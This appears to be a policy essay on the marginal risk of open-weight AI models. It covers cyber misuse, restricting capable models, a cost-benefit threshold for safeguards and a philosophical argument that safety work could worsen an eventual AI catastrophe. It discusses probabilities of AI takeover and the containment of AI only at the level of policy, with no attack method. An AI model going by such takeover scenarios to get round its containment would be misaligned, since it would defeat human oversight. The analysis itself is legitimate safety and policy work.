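1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Here, lone hackers, small groups and governments look for flaws they can use to break in.
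2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automatic tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders use the same tools, protect their systems in several layers, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had used one successfully for this purpose. They also doubted that a closed model would be much safer, because its owner can't easily tell a burglar's request from a security engineer's.
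5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use language models too, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep the better tools and invest in using them, and that improved models would not greatly change the balance.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. But when they applied the same test to sexual images of real people made without consent, they found that open models added considerable risk, because amateurs could make such images on a phone or laptop and the available defences were poor.

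The answers on software flaws look different in late 2026. At step four, there are now reported attacks with an open model, and closed models have completed long simulated break-ins. The assumptions at step six are also weaker, since Hugging Face did not have the better tools when it needed them. These changes do not prove that the marginal risk is high, which would require comparing how far similar attackers get with and without an open model. But the 2024 verdict is no longer a reliable description of today's models.

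Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not enough to decide whether to publish a model, because it leaves out the benefits of publishing and any dangers that nobody has thought of. The result also depends on what the model is compared with. If each of ten new open models lets attackers succeed 5 per cent more often than the one before, each release seems to add little risk, but together they raise the number of successful attacks by 63 per cent. Developers can guard against this by also comparing each model with what was available at a fixed earlier date.

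### What a lock achieves if it lasts months

The leading companies now restrict access to some of their models' abilities and sell the rest. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive work.

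Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models, have also become more restrictive. Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of new models, and China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. In early December DeepSeek announced conditions for publishing the weights of its most capable models, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. Approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's own service does not cover publishing its weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). Before publishing a model, DeepSeek will test it with the service's filters off, much as someone who downloaded it could run it. DeepSeek has not yet withheld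 any model under the policy.

Locking away a capable model may not keep its abilities from the public for long. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. If that gap persists, then about four months after a company locks away a model with a dangerous ability, someone else may publish a model with the same ability.

A four-month head start can still be valuable if defenders use it. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders who get it first repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. When an equally good open model appears four months later, about 410 flaws are left for attackers. If defenders repair only a twentieth each month, about 815 are left, and restricting the model has achieved little. Defenders also get a head start with each new closed model, as long as open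 models stay behind.

Locking a model away for four months would help far less against a biological threat than against a software one. People can repair software in days, but a new vaccine usually takes much longer to develop, test and distribute. Against a biological threat, the delay would mainly give governments time for quicker measures, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

Zuckerberg opposes even a one-month delay to American releases because he fears that foreign rivals would pull ahead. But he wants companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access. He also allows that the government might have "some period of advantage" with advanced systems. Such early access would give defenders a head start, and it would work well if training took long enough and the unfinished versions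 could find most of the flaws. The disagreement is therefore partly about who should get the head start and whether a release should wait for the repairs.

Governments can try to keep capable models restricted for longer, but not by chasing files that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious one, since the largest models need so much of it. The United States has a more basic gap in its precautions. In August 2026, Business Standard reports, the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, even though nobody can recall these models if a fault turns up later.

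### How sure one must be to do without safeguards

A lock is one safeguard among several, and all of them cost something. A simple calculation shows how unlikely a disaster has to be before a safeguard is no longer worth its cost. Let p be the probability of the disaster without the safeguard, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the expected loss that the safeguard removes, and C the safeguard's cost. The safeguard saves p × r × L on average, so it pays when:

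p > C / (r × L)

For illustration only, let C be 1, r be 0.5 and L be 1,000, all in the same units where units apply. The threshold is then:

1 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent

With these numbers, doing without the safeguard makes sense only if a person is more than 99.8 per cent sure that the disaster will not happen. Even Belrose and Pope's estimate of about 1 per cent for a catastrophic takeover is five times the 0.2 per cent threshold. But if a lock lasts only a few months and removes just a twentieth of the expected loss, the threshold rises to 2 per cent, and on their estimate the lock would not be worth having.

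Many people distrust the probabilities in such sums. Big Technology says that adding a percentage to a guess makes it look like mathematics. This is a serious objection. If someone's range for the probability, p, runs from 0.01 to 10 per cent, it includes the threshold, and she can't use the formula to decide what to do. The loss, L, is also a guess. If it is a million instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to one in 500,000, so an advocate could justify almost any safeguard by imagining a large enough disaster.

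The objection applies equally to people who want no safeguards. By rejecting an effective measure that imposes little burden, they are betting that p is very low. When nobody can estimate p well, it makes sense to start with safeguards that impose little burden, work against many dangers and can be removed later. Keeping a model closed while testers examine it meets these conditions better than a permanent ban on publishing.

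Shermer's objection that doomsday requires a long chain of conditions to hold is an argument for a low p. For the objection to succeed, the chain must be long enough to bring p below the threshold. If each link has a 50 per cent chance of holding once the earlier links have held, eight links give a probability of 0.39 per cent, which is still above the threshold in the example, and nine bring it just below. If each link has an 80 per cent chance, it takes 28 links to get below the threshold.

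Yampolskiy replies that there are also many chains. If two separate chains each have nine links with an even chance of holding, the probability that at least one chain holds is about 0.39 per cent, which is above the threshold again. But this reply is limited because different chains can share a link. If they all require an ability that AI never acquires, they all fail, however many there are.

### What safeguards cost

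Besides a developer's bill for testing, the cost C includes the research that nobody can do on a closed model, the help that Hugging Face could not get, and higher prices. Cybernews reports that the online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers from American closed models to Chinese open-weight ones. A government that prevented companies from using such models would impose those higher prices on every company in a similar position.

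A safeguard can also create its own danger. Suppose locking up the best models adds one chance in 1,000 that a small group will seize power, and that this would be as bad as the original disaster. In the example, this adds 1 to the cost and doubles the threshold to 0.4 per cent. Zuckerberg and LeCun think the added danger is much larger than that. If they are right, locking up a model could do more harm than good even if the model is dangerous. Their argument then depends on which danger is greater, not on AI being safe.

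Adding up the harms and benefits also doesn't show who bears the losses. When criminals misuse a published model, most of the loss falls on people with no connection to the company that released it. If the company locks the model up instead, the loss falls on researchers, small firms and people in poorer countries who could have adapted it to their own languages. Neither group has much say in the company's decision.

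### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne think AI is dangerous, but in *AI Safety* they object that safety work may make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so a fall that would have broken a few bones may kill her. A kind spectator should therefore refuse to give it to her.

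Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will probably be more powerful when it comes.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

In a simple model, making AI safer could increase the expected damage from its first failure. Suppose a failure in the first year would cause 1.2 units of damage, and a failure in each later year would cause a fifth more than one the year before. If AI has a 50% chance of failing in any year, the expected damage from the first failure is 1.5 units. If better safety halves that chance to 25%, the expected damage doubles to 3 units, because the first failure tends to come later, when it does more damage.

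Cappelen and colleagues consider several replies, including that of an optimist who rejects the first premise and hopes that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators, and that near-perfect safety is very hard to achieve, while powerful machines can do damage almost at random. They think using AI to improve safety wouldn't be enough, since a single period in which the danger got ahead of safety could be disastrous.

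Others want to limit the damage when a failure occurs, as a net would under the climber. The three philosophers support ordinary measures of this kind, provided they do not speed up the development of more powerful AI, but think that none would be strong enough for the worst failures. They concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would help the climber hold on and let her slow a fall, so they could be a good idea even if she climbed higher.

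A further reply is that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb, though they admit they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks the first bad fall would end all climbing. They overlook smaller accidents, which are a better source of lessons. They count an event as a failure only if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the attack on Hugging Face was not a failure by their definition, yet OpenAI and others learned a good deal from it. Safety work that postpones the first catastrophe also gives people more time to learn from small accidents, which could make the catastrophe less likely to happen at all.

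The argument therefore depends on failure being certain. In the small model, suppose that better safety also creates a 60 per cent chance that no such failure ever happens, and leaves the expected damage at 3 if one does. The expected damage is then 1.2, below the original 1.5. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to think that lasting safety would be difficult, but those reasons do not show that failure is certain. They also point out that a superintelligence might ignore us.

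Their third premise is more convincing for some safeguards than for others. Training that makes a model seem reliable is a lot like chalk, because it encourages owners to give the model more power. A sandbox can have the same effect if it makes a company confident enough to train something stronger. A limit on how powerful new models may be has the opposite effect, because it stops the climber from going higher. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their view. Anyone who accepts their argument has more reason to stop building stronger systems than to build them without safeguards. The argument also assumes that AI threatens human existence, so it can't support the claim that AI is inherently safe and need not be contained.
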